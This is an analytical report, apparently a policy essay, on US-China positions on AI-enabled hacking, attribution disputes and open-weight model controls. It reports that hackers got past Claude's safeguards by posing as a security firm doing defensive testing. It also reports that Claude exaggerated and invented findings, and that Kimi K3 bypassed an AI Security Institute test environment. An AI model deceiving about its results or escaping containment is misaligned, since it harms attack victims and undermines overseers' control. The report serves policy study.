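This suspicion makes testing harder, because outside testers may want a model's weights, code and training data to check thoroughly how well it can hack. In Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a participant in unofficial talks between the two countries reports that some Chinese experts fear joint tests could become a channel for spying on Chinese developers and on sensitive industrial or government data. A government can therefore see a test meant to prevent attacks with AI as an attack on its own AI. Tests that only put questions to the model would expose less, but they would make it harder for each side to verify the other's promises.

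In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Matt Sheehan suggests a more modest exchange in which the two governments would share fairly general information about how they test AI. He acknowledges that learning to test for a dangerous ability can also help a country build it.

### Mythos and who could use it

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026. It was a general-purpose model, but according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, it found and exploited zero-day flaws (ones unknown to the software's makers) in every major operating system and web browser. It could also link several flaws into a longer attack.

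Anthropic withheld the model from general release to keep hackers from exploiting it. At first, only Anthropic's own researchers, a few trusted partners and vetted security researchers had access. Most of the flaws were still unrepaired, so the company could not publish their details either. This gave the chosen defenders time to fix their software before attackers had a comparable tool, but everyone else had to wait for the repairs.

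In June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, explain that this effectively disabled the models for every customer. Two weeks later the government let some "trusted" American companies use Mythos, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). By early July the government had lifted the restriction on foreign nationals.

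Some of the strongest objections came from people who defend computer systems. Dozens of security experts complained in an open letter that the order had "taken the best models away" from defenders while America's adversaries were advancing rapidly (*Cybersecurity vets protest 'dangerous' US government ban on Anthropic's most powerful models*, 2026). They wanted access restored to people like themselves, and their reference to adversaries suggests they were not arguing for China to have the model too.

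### How the Chinese discussion changed

Chinese official documents contained little about hacking with AI before Mythos. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 did not address it, according to AI Safety in China. TC260's September 2025 guidelines on AI emergencies listed hacking advice, but as a kind of harmful content that a system might produce.

Chinese officials had mixed reactions to Mythos at first. Sheehan said in May that he had heard different accounts from people who deal with different parts of the bureaucracy. Some officials apparently thought it was a new version of a familiar cyber problem, while others seemed shaken and wanted to talk about it.

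Other Chinese commentators focused on who controlled the model. Li (2026) warned in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* that the concentration of power in a few technology giants could intensify geopolitical competition. Li works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security.

Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos the AI era's "cyber nuclear weapon" in a conference speech quoted in Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a "Chinese Mythos"* (2026). According to OODA Loop, he argued that China needed its own offensive and defensive system and could not leave such a capability solely in American hands. The speech is weak evidence of what the government thought because Zhou also had a commercial interest. In late June, his company unveiled two models for detecting threats and for finding and exploiting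 flaws.

Better evidence came in August and September. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported that Chinese officials privately feared someone could turn Mythos into an offensive cyber weapon. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, then made the concern public in his article of 13 September.

Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, quotes the article at more length than Reuters did and partly clarifies whom Chen suspects. Chen wrote that "some countries and organizations" could rapidly find large numbers of flaws, connect them into attacks and complete complex hacking tasks, so the attackers he has in mind include governments. He did not claim that anyone had used Mythos or GPT-5.5-Cyber against China, or discuss China's own hacking.

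Chen listed six AI risks, including hacking, and began with threats to political and ideological security. He also criticised export controls and "closed-source ecosystems". In Cowhig's (2026) translation, he describes AI as a new arena for rivalry among major powers and calls for self-reliance. Chen seems to regard the hacking threat and China's reliance on foreign technology as parts of one problem, because a rival that controls the best models can both use them to attack China and deny China access to them.

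Other events besides Mythos contributed to this change. The Hugging Face break-in came in July. In September, a small team of California programmers said it had used AI to build a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that could compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, says in Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) that such incidents, along with jumps in AI's abilities and the automation of AI development, made AI a higher priority for the government.

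The damage so far is smaller than some of the language suggests. Martin notes that reports of software flaws reached record levels after June without a matching rise in observed cyberattacks. Defenders may be finding the flaws first, or some attacks may have succeeded without anyone noticing yet.

### The case for open models in defence

Chinese developers say that security teams need models they can inspect, modify and run themselves. After the July break-in, for example, Hugging Face used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to analyse what the agents had done, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. The developers' argument is sensible because an investigator has to show the model malicious code, and a cautious filter may not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. A team that has downloaded a model also keeps it if a foreign government changes its export rules.

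But this is a single case, and it involved analysing an attack that had already happened. The gaps CAISI found in GLM-5.2's refusals help attackers as well as investigators. GLM-5.2 is also much weaker than Mythos at hacking, so a Chinese security team that relies on it has full control of the model but less capability.

In version 3.0, TC260 criticises closed models because the company alone designs the safety mechanisms and outsiders can hardly audit them. It also criticises open models, because users can weaken or remove those mechanisms and the developer cannot repair every copy.

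### Where the two threat models meet and part

Chen and the Five Eyes agencies give much the same warning about cheaper and faster attacks on infrastructure. The main difference is that each government is worried about someone else's AI model being used to attack its own power grid.

Chinese and American policies match more closely on autonomous intrusion, which TC260 and California's law both cover, perhaps because there is no foreign attacker to argue about. Both countries have also had a model get past its restrictions. Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a testing environment at the British AI Security Institute in August, a month after the Hugging Face break-in. Kevin Xu, an American technology investor, thinks the effect of unsupervised agents on cybersecurity would "rank very high" among the Chinese government's concerns. Engineers from the two countries could probably compare methods of containing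 agents without revealing much about how to attack anyone, so this is one of the easier subjects for cooperation.

Dependence on foreign technology divides the two sides much more deeply. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that China fears "security" may become a tool for restricting its technological development. Better tests of hacking ability would not remove that fear and could make it worse, since a high score might be used to justify an export ban.

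China and the West also have different interests in who gets the best defensive tools. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, describes a scenario in which a Chinese laboratory matches Mythos about nine months later. By then the rest of the world may have repaired its software, leaving China with the most unrepaired flaws for criminals to exploit. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a similar outcome, in which a powerful open model from a Chinese company does most of its financial damage to other Chinese companies. These are only scenarios, but the timing is plausible, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in the spring that Chinese developers were six to twelve months behind Mythos.

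China may have more of these tools than its officials imply. CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* mentions suggestions that China developed its own version of Mythos a few years ago. If that is true, China's intelligence services may have little need for the American model, but a secret hacking tool would not necessarily help a Chinese hospital or bank repair its systems.

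The disadvantage is probably smallest for software that people use in both countries. When Anthropic's partners get a flaw in a common browser fixed, Chinese users can install the fix too. The disadvantage is probably larger for programs used mainly in China, because most of the companies with early access to Mythos had little reason to check them.

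## What AI hacking do the United States and China accuse each other of?

American companies accuse hackers linked to the Chinese state of using AI to break into businesses and government agencies. Chinese police accuse the US National Security Agency (NSA) of using AI agents against the 2025 Asian Winter Games in Harbin. Outsiders can check very little of the evidence about AI in either case. The Chinese accusation with the most published technical detail concerns an intrusion at the national time centre and does not involve AI.

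### How investigators decide who did it

Attribution is a judgement about who carried out an attack, based on evidence and made with a degree of confidence. Investigators have to identify the computer the attack came from, the people who used it and whoever gave them orders. The computer is the easiest to identify because its address usually appears in the victim's logs. But attackers often rent servers in other countries, so an American address does not show that the attacker was American.

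Investigators try to identify the people behind an attack by comparing it with earlier ones. They look for the same code or servers, and consider the targets, the language and the hours the attackers worked. Most of these clues are weak alone. For example, working hours that fit Beijing also fit Singapore and Perth, which share its time zone.

Shared code is stronger evidence, unless it had already leaked, because then anyone could have downloaded it. In 2022 the Chinese company Pangu Lab blamed the Equation Group, a name for hackers linked to the NSA, for an intrusion it had noticed in 2013. It matched the intrusion to tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers had since published, as Schneier (2022) noted in *Details of an NSA Hacking Operation*. The intrusion came before the leak, so a copycat is unlikely.

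Investigators used to suspect a state when an attack was unusually sophisticated, but AI weakens that clue too. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic wrote that sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind an operation, since lone hackers now use AI for work that once took a skilled team. Some also run models on stolen accounts, which makes their activity look like a legitimate customer's.

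Investigators often rate their confidence in individual claims as low, medium or high, depending on how good they think their evidence is. Anthropic, for example, described an operation to track and recruit Uyghurs in Syria as aligned with the Chinese government, but it had only low confidence that the person responsible was a contractor for Chinese state security and not part of the agency itself.

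Reports on break-ins usually include "indicators of compromise", as the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains. These are technical traces, such as server addresses, that other defenders can look for in their own systems. Investigators may hold back other evidence so that attackers don't learn how they were detected, and victims often prefer to stay anonymous. An AI company also has private evidence in the attackers' conversations with its model. Anthropic promises on its *Threat Intelligence* page to work out who is responsible "where the evidence allows", but the company itself judges whether the evidence is sufficient.

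### The campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. Hackers targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) reports that Anthropic concluded "with high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible.

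The hackers had built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A person chose a target, and several copies of Claude then examined its systems, found weaknesses, broke in and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. The hackers had convinced Claude that it was helping a security company test defences.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In its example of one break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the results. People still decided when to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords and what data to take.

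The estimate probably leaves out much of the hardest human work. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the system was the most difficult part and that people had done it. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten people without AI. The case is therefore better evidence of AI increasing what skilled hackers can do than of AI turning beginners into hackers.

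Claude also made mistakes that slowed the hackers down. It exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Klein gave CyberScoop some of the reasons for blaming China but said he could not reveal all the evidence. The group's servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. The overlap is probably the most important clue, but Anthropic did not publish the details outsiders would need to check it.

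### Doubts about the report, and Beijing's reply

Most critics questioned how much AI had done, and paid less attention to whether China was responsible. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise and described standard techniques that defenders could already detect. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but said readers still couldn't tell which tasks AI had accelerated. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared technical indicators privately with companies and research laboratories.

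Others suspected Anthropic's motives. The researcher Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt", according to Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried US senator that people seeking "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. LeCun meant that established companies could use such fears to get rules that suit them. Anthropic benefits if people believe its models are powerful, but it also had to admit that spies had got past its safeguards.

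Doubts about whether AI could do this kind of work now seem less justified. The Hugging Face break-in ten months later makes Anthropic's account of what Claude did easier to believe, but does not prove it.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose developer could watch them, when they could have built something private. She suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. Anthropic's later report describes Chinese police, security officials and weapons researchers using Claude for ordinary office work and programming, which points to a simpler explanation. They apparently found it useful enough to risk exposure.

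Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian answered the accusation the day after Anthropic published it. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, he said he was not familiar with the specifics, but he rejected "groundless" accusations made without evidence and said China opposes hacking and fights it in accordance with the law. The Western critics made a similar complaint about evidence, although some Western companies could see the indicators that Anthropic shared privately.

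### Anthropic's cases from 2026

The main Chinese hacking case in the September 2026 report concerns a group whose members probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two of them were undergraduates. The group targeted about fifty organisations, and took student data from an education company and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. Its AI agents searched for unknown flaws in security products, even while the members were away. One of these searches found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

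Anthropic calls this an espionage operation but does not expressly attribute it to the Chinese state. The group investigated foreign governments' networks, and thirteen of its agents collected public military and policy documents of the kind state intelligence services want. But it also targeted more than a dozen Chinese companies, and its members did their own hands-on hacking only against victims in China. They could have been contractors, criminals or students building a reputation. One of them was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company.

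The other hacking cases came from several countries. Anthropic linked one to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. In that case, AI agents rebuilt the malicious software whenever security products detected it. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole data belonging to about 200 customers of one software company. A lone French-speaking activist got into at least 14 of 42 political and media organisations and related companies. Anthropic published technical indicators for the Russian case and several of the criminal ones, which partly answers Beaumont's complaint about the earlier report.

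Many of the China-linked cases did not involve breaking into computers. A municipal cyber police unit used Claude to monitor public opinion and write daily reports, and a state security bureau profiled dissidents overseas. Klein said that AI was making surveillance cheaper but not changing whom governments target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). In another case, a researcher built software for planning attacks on air defences, with a default list of 12 targets in Taiwan.

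Anthropic also accused seven Chinese AI laboratories of illicit distillation, secretly collecting a model's answers to train a rival model. It counted more than 151 million such exchanges by Alibaba between May and July 2026. Two days before Anthropic's report, the FBI, NSA and CISA made similar accusations against Chinese developers and said the activity was "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of malicious AI distillation* (2026). These accusations concern copying AI, not hacking with it, so including them in a count of AI hacking would exaggerate how much of it Anthropic had found by Chinese actors.

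In late 2025 Microsoft reported that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had significantly increased their use of AI for cyberattacks on the United States and for online deception, according to The Star. OpenAI had earlier found that a Chinese security operation built an AI tool to report on critical posts in Western countries. In July 2026 Microsoft described how attackers were stealing data from hotel guests, and Anthropic later linked the same method to its Russian case. Google published its own report on distillation in 2026.

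American companies' reports on misuse are unlikely to give a balanced picture of which governments hack with AI. Anthropic bars users in China, so any Chinese agency breaks its rules just by using the service. An American agency that used a model with the developer's permission would presumably not appear in a report on misuse.

### What Chinese agencies accuse the NSA of

China rarely disclosed specific attacks on its networks before 2022, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China accuses US of tens of thousands of cyberattacks* (2022). That began to change that year, when the National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC), a state agency, accused the NSA of tens of thousands of attacks on Chinese targets, including a research university.

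CVERC's report on the Harbin games, reproduced in NetEase's *官方披露!哈尔滨亚冬会遭境外攻击27万次* (2025), counts 270,167 foreign attacks on the event's computer systems between 26 January and 14 February 2025. About 63 per cent came from American addresses. In attacks on the surrounding province's infrastructure, however, 38 million came from the Netherlands and 12 million from the United States. CVERC explained this by saying that American intelligence agencies often attack through servers in the Netherlands and Germany. It "highly" suspected that the US government was behind the attacks, citing their methods, tools, timing and language, but did not mention AI.

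The totals are poor evidence of who was responsible. CVERC's own report traces most of the malicious activity against the games to servers at DigitalOcean, an American cloud company that rents them to the public. Attackers from another country could have hidden behind these American addresses, just as American attackers could have hidden behind Dutch ones. The methods and tools would be better evidence, but the report does not explain how they point to the US government.

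Twelve days later, on 15 April, Harbin police named three alleged NSA agents, offered a reward for information about them, and accused the University of California and Virginia Tech of taking part in the attacks. China's state broadcaster CCTV reported that police had conclusive evidence and that investigators had traced the attacks with help from unnamed countries. A Chinese security executive told CCTV that the tracing had also implicated American universities. But the details CCTV gave were about the universities' NSA funding and recognition for cybersecurity teaching, which don't show that they attacked anyone.

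The police and the security companies that helped them also linked the attacks to AI. *Police hunt three NSA agents over cyberattacks* (Cui, 2025) reports that AI "most likely" assisted the attackers. Zhou Hongyi, whose company 360 took part in the investigation, was more certain. He said the attack code showed that AI agents had planned the operation, looked for weaknesses and monitored traffic, and that AI had clearly written some of the code.

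Zhou did not publicly explain how he could tell. Even if AI wrote the code, a person could have asked a chatbot for it and carried out the attack by hand. Zhou also sells AI security products. His claim could still be true, because the NSA may have had better tools in February 2025 than the public did. Zhou made his claim seven months before Anthropic announced what it called the "first reported" campaign of this kind. He did not estimate how much of the work AI had done, so the two claims don't necessarily conflict.

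Cui reports that the NSA's attacks peaked on 3 February, but CVERC's count of all foreign attacks on the games peaked on 8 February. The police were presumably referring to a smaller group of attacks, but they did not explain how investigators had separated these from the rest.

In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. The ministry said an attack could have disrupted communications, finance and power. China's national cyber emergency centre, CNCERT, published a much fuller technical account than CVERC had for Harbin. According to CNCERT, the NSA began spying on the phones of more than ten employees in March 2022 and later used stolen login details to enter the centre's computers. CNCERT says the NSA used 42 hacking tools in all, but does not allege any use of AI.

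CNCERT lists server addresses and compares one of the main tools with DanderSpritz, an NSA hacking platform that the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2017. It found closely related code and similar ways of staying hidden on a computer. This is the kind of evidence that Western critics wanted from Anthropic. It isn't conclusive, because another attacker could have developed the leaked code further. The components' creation dates, which run from 2016 to 2018, don't rule this out.

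The United States has neither admitted nor denied these operations. The NSA told CyberScoop, when responding about the time centre, that it "does not confirm nor deny allegations in the media regarding its operations." TechInformed reported that the US embassy in Beijing declined to discuss the details and called China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks.

Western commentators often see such accusations as an attempt to distract from China's own hacking, as The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center* notes. Two months earlier, agencies from more than a dozen countries had blamed three Chinese technology companies for espionage around the world. China's motive is a reason to treat the claim with caution, but it does not account for the similarities in the code.

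### Comparing the accusations

| Case | Accuser | Published evidence | Role of AI | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign against about 30 organisations, 2025 | Anthropic, a company | Description of each stage, without technical indicators | 80 to 90 per cent of tactical work | High that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible |
| Hunan group, 2026 | Anthropic, a company | Description of the members and their automated systems | Agents searched for flaws and collected information unattended | No stated level for a link to the state |
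| Harbin games, first report | CVERC, a state agency | Attack counts, source countries and types of attack | None | "Highly" suspects US government support |
| Harbin games, police notice | Harbin police, with security companies | Three names, the targets and a general description | Agents planned attacks, looked for flaws and wrote code | "Conclusive" for the attacks, "most likely" for the use of AI |
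| National time centre | Ministry of State Security and CNCERT, state agencies | Dates, tools, code comparisons and server addresses | None | "Irrefutable" |

The accusations that give AI the largest role are among the hardest to check, partly because each accuser tends to have only part of the evidence. A victim's logs record what an attacker did, but usually not whether a person or a model chose each step. An AI company can see the instructions given to its model, but often only some of the damage. Investigators would ideally combine both kinds of evidence to confirm that AI ran an attack, which is difficult when the victim is in China and the AI company is American.

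Anthropic uses graded confidence labels that leave room for doubt, while the Chinese side uses the word "irrefutable". Despite this stronger wording, CNCERT's account of the time centre gives outsiders more to examine than Anthropic's "high confidence" judgement in 2025.

### What follows for policy

Both governments can sincerely call AI-enabled hacking a common danger while each regards the other as a main attacker. CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an American think-tank paper published after the Hugging Face break-in, describes China as the world's most prolific state hacker. Chinese state security officials have made similar accusations against the NSA. If the two governments jointly promised to prevent "malicious use", each could therefore assume that the promise mainly restricts the other.

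Neither government has clearly given up such operations. China says it opposes all hacking, but American officials don't believe it. An American report said Chinese officials had indicated that China was behind attacks on US infrastructure. It also said the Trump administration planned "more aggressive cyber strikes" against China. Asked about the report in April 2025, the Chinese foreign ministry called it disinformation (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Media's Distorted and False Report*, 2025). The NSA neither confirms nor denies its operations, which leaves it free to continue them.

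The accusations also encourage each country to rely less on the other's technology. In CCTV's report on Harbin, a CVERC engineer advised people who handle secrets to avoid American computer products and called for greater use of Chinese ones. Anthropic, which had already banned customers in China, tightened its terms in September 2025. Sharing fewer products may reduce the ways to spy, but it also leaves each country's investigators with less evidence about attacks on the other.

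Mistaken attribution could become a greater danger as AI improves. If a small criminal group can mount an attack that looks like the work of an intelligence service, a government may blame its rival and retaliate. The United States and China would both benefit from avoiding that, even if they intend to keep spying on each other. They could use the incident channel they agreed on in September 2026 to ask about an attack before responding, although the other government might lie.

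Criminal hacking is a better starting point for cooperation. In the Hunan case, for example, the American company Anthropic discovered people in China who were breaking into Chinese companies. Chinese police would normally want to know, and a warning could have helped the victims. But if the hackers were also working for Chinese intelligence, the warning would have revealed Anthropic's detection methods, the same problem as in the chikungunya case. Anthropic says it generally shares its findings with "authorities and industry partners", but does not specify whether these include Chinese authorities.

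## How do the two sides treat models anyone can download?

China and the United States both encourage companies to publish model weights, although doing so gives up most of a company's power to stop misuse. China proposed export controls on AI in October 2026, but they would allow most open releases. American politicians want to keep Chinese open models out of sensitive work in the United States, but this restriction would not stop an attacker from downloading one. The EU places legal duties on developers of the most capable open models. Moonshot made a model worse at hacking before publishing it, which is one of the more concrete steps taken against misuse.

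### Why open weights are a hard case

Policy on open weights is a good test of how seriously a government takes misuse, because restricting them has commercial and political drawbacks. Banning an account loses a company one customer, but a company that keeps its weights private may lose the developers who build on its models, and its government may lose influence in countries that rely on those models.

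The two sides largely agree about the danger. In *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026), the state newspaper China Daily quoted Bengio and colleagues' warning that open-weight models "cannot be recalled once released". Xu also quoted the researcher Stephen Casper, who said developers have "a pretty rich toolkit" for making closed models safe. For open models, he thought the main bottlenecks were risk management and governance, which includes deciding which models are too dangerous to publish.

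Chinese companies have commercial reasons to release their models openly. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu (Z.AI), said American customers won't accept a Chinese company's paid online service, so Zhipu has to release open models to enter that market. At Moonshot, researchers favoured open release but the marketing team wanted closed models for their stronger revenue, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*.

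### Why Chinese officials support open release

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. The next day Xi Jinping urged the World Artificial Intelligence Conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports. In the same speech, he called for measures against loss of control and malicious use.

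*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) explains why these aims seem compatible in Beijing. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to a model whose weights they have. Banks, ministries and the armed forces can run it offline on secret data, and no foreign company can cut them off. Open release also lets developers around the world improve Chinese models, which partly makes up for China's shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent as much computing power as the United States. Chinese officials can therefore regard open weights as a security measure, which probably explains why warnings about misuse haven't led them to restrict publication.

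TC260's treatment of open models has also become more even-handed. In 2025 it warned that criminals could use them to train malicious models. The 2026 entry lists the faults of closed and open models side by side, under the category of unreliable safety mechanisms, and doesn't mention criminals. The faults it lists for closed models include safety rules that users can't adjust and that don't account well for context.

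Some Chinese legal scholars want firmer limits. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would file basic models with a regulator, submit frontier models to security assessment and export controls, and generally not publish core technology that affects national security.

Huang Li, another scholar, proposes a "negative list" of models that developers would not be allowed to publish. The list, which remains an academic proposal, would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or help find flaws in computer systems. The weapons test is the narrower of the two and resembles a Western capability threshold. The computer-flaw test, read literally, would cover almost every good programming model, including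 Kimi K3.

A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing models changes little. The engineer argued that most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which has enough, already has better models. This argument is reasonable for mass hacking campaigns but weaker for biological weapons, because a terrorist group seeking advice on a pathogen needs only one working copy, which it could run on rented servers.

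### What the October export controls would change

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and its science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the list of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. The proposal would ban the export of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and require a licence to export AI technology that helps find software flaws.

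The commerce ministry's spokesperson said that non-state actors or malicious entities could endanger national security and humanity's common security if they obtained such technology. Bessent had described a similar threat in May. The ministry also wants to ban exports of certain technology involving pathogens, but it lists the proposed ban under biomedicine and doesn't mention AI when explaining it.

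According to Rong Zhihui (2026), writing in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, the controls would also restrict a large general-purpose model if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable models. California's law uses almost the same computing threshold. None of the three conditions measures whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

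The treatment of a restricted model depends mostly on how it reaches foreign users:

| Route | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Website, app or paid connection to the developer's servers | Outside the controls |
| Weights the developer has already published | Exempt |
| Weights the developer publishes in future | Automatic licence |
| Unpublished model on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
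| Unpublished model installed on other servers abroad | Subject to export licensing |

Rong concludes that the open versions of Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max will face no real limit, although both have more than 2 trillion parameters. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also above that size, but it is closed, so it does not qualify for the exemption for open models. The controls would therefore be looser for models that anyone can retrain than for models whose developers can still supervise them.

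The policy makes more sense as a way to stop foreign companies from acquiring Chinese technology than as a way to prevent misuse. Rong traces it partly to Manus, a company that developed its AI agent in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to be bought by Meta before Chinese regulators blocked the deal. The United States made a similar choice in a January 2025 rule that would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models but not for published weights. The government withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect.

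The ministry took comments until 15 November. In the meantime, companies must register before transferring listed technology abroad or licensing it for foreign use. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a state-media account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). Registration mainly records the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology's purpose and the expected price. Officials therefore learn that a model is going abroad, but not necessarily how much it could help an attacker.

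Registration could still become useful if officials started asking for test results. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. The last days before publication are an obvious candidate, because a licence can't retrieve a file once thousands of people have copied it. A column in The Straits Times, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), interprets the proposal as a sign that Beijing can stop the outflow of open models, though it isn't doing so now.

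### What Moonshot and Zhipu did

Eight days after the proposal, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had reduced the model's hacking ability (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). The company had removed cyberattack material from training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

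The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still published a model far better at hacking. This was a real sacrifice, because skill at writing attacks overlaps with programming skill, which customers pay for. But anyone worried about the spread of hacking ability would care more about the rise from 33 to 81 per cent than about the 9.5 points Moonshot gave up.

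Removing a skill has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because a jailbreak can't bring back something the model never learned. An unskilled attacker who downloads K3.1 Pro gets a somewhat less reliable tool, but a skilled one could retrain it on a private collection of attack code. K3.1 Pro has the same base model as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so Moonshot probably left in place whatever the base model had learned about hacking.

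Filtering dangerous material out of training data from the start seems to work better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological threats before training small models from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such material, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in their input. TC260's request to keep weapons data out of training has the same weakness. Dangerous knowledge is probably also easier to filter out in biology than in hacking, where it overlaps more with ordinary programming.

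Concordia AI reported in September that Zhipu chose a staged release for GLM-5.3. In a staged release, a developer widens access step by step, for example by offering a model to selected testers or through its own website before publishing the weights. During the early stages, the developer can watch for misuse, fix faults and let defenders use the model first. It can't supervise anyone who downloads the weights, so staging prevents lasting harm only if the developer is willing to cancel their publication.

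Moonshot also left a short gap between announcing its models and publishing their weights. It published Kimi K3's weights after 11 days, a day ahead of schedule, and K3.1 Pro's on 4 November, again after 11 days. That may be long enough to notice an obvious fault in the model, but in that time software companies could hardly fix many of the flaws such a model might find.

### What Western governments and companies do

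The Trump administration also wants open models, provided they are American. Its 2025 Action Plan calls for "leading open models founded on American values", as quoted in the newsletter essay *Flooding the AI Frontier*. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models that August, partly in response to Chinese competition. It first retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that the result stayed below its threshold for High capability. This test suits open-weight models because it measures how dangerous an attacker could make them.

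American companies keep their most capable models closed, and often their older ones too, as Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out. Keeping a model closed lets a company monitor use and ban accounts, but it also protects revenue, so it is weak evidence that the company fears misuse. Some Chinese companies also keep models closed, including ByteDance with its Doubao models.

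Concern in Congress is largely about American dependence on Chinese models. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. The chairs consider this a security risk and think removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

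These measures could protect a power company from a hidden backdoor, but they would do little to stop an extremist or criminal, who doesn't depend on federal contracts and can download the same model from anywhere. More American open models would give attackers more choices unless developers limited the models' capabilities. A complete ban on Chinese open models, which the administration has floated, would also do little to stop such attackers. It would upset many American companies too, as KrASIA reports that firms large and small object to restricting open models, whatever their origin.

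The EU deals with misuse more directly. Its AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless they carry systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk whether or not they publish the weights. Signatories to the Code of Practice no longer have to protect weights against theft once they have published them, so the assessment before publication matters much more for an open model.

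In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel criticize governments "from Brussels to Beijing" for promoting open AI while leaving its risks largely unaddressed. The criticism fits Washington and Beijing well, but it is somewhat unfair to Brussels because of the duties the EU imposes.

### Who gains from openness, and who bears the risk

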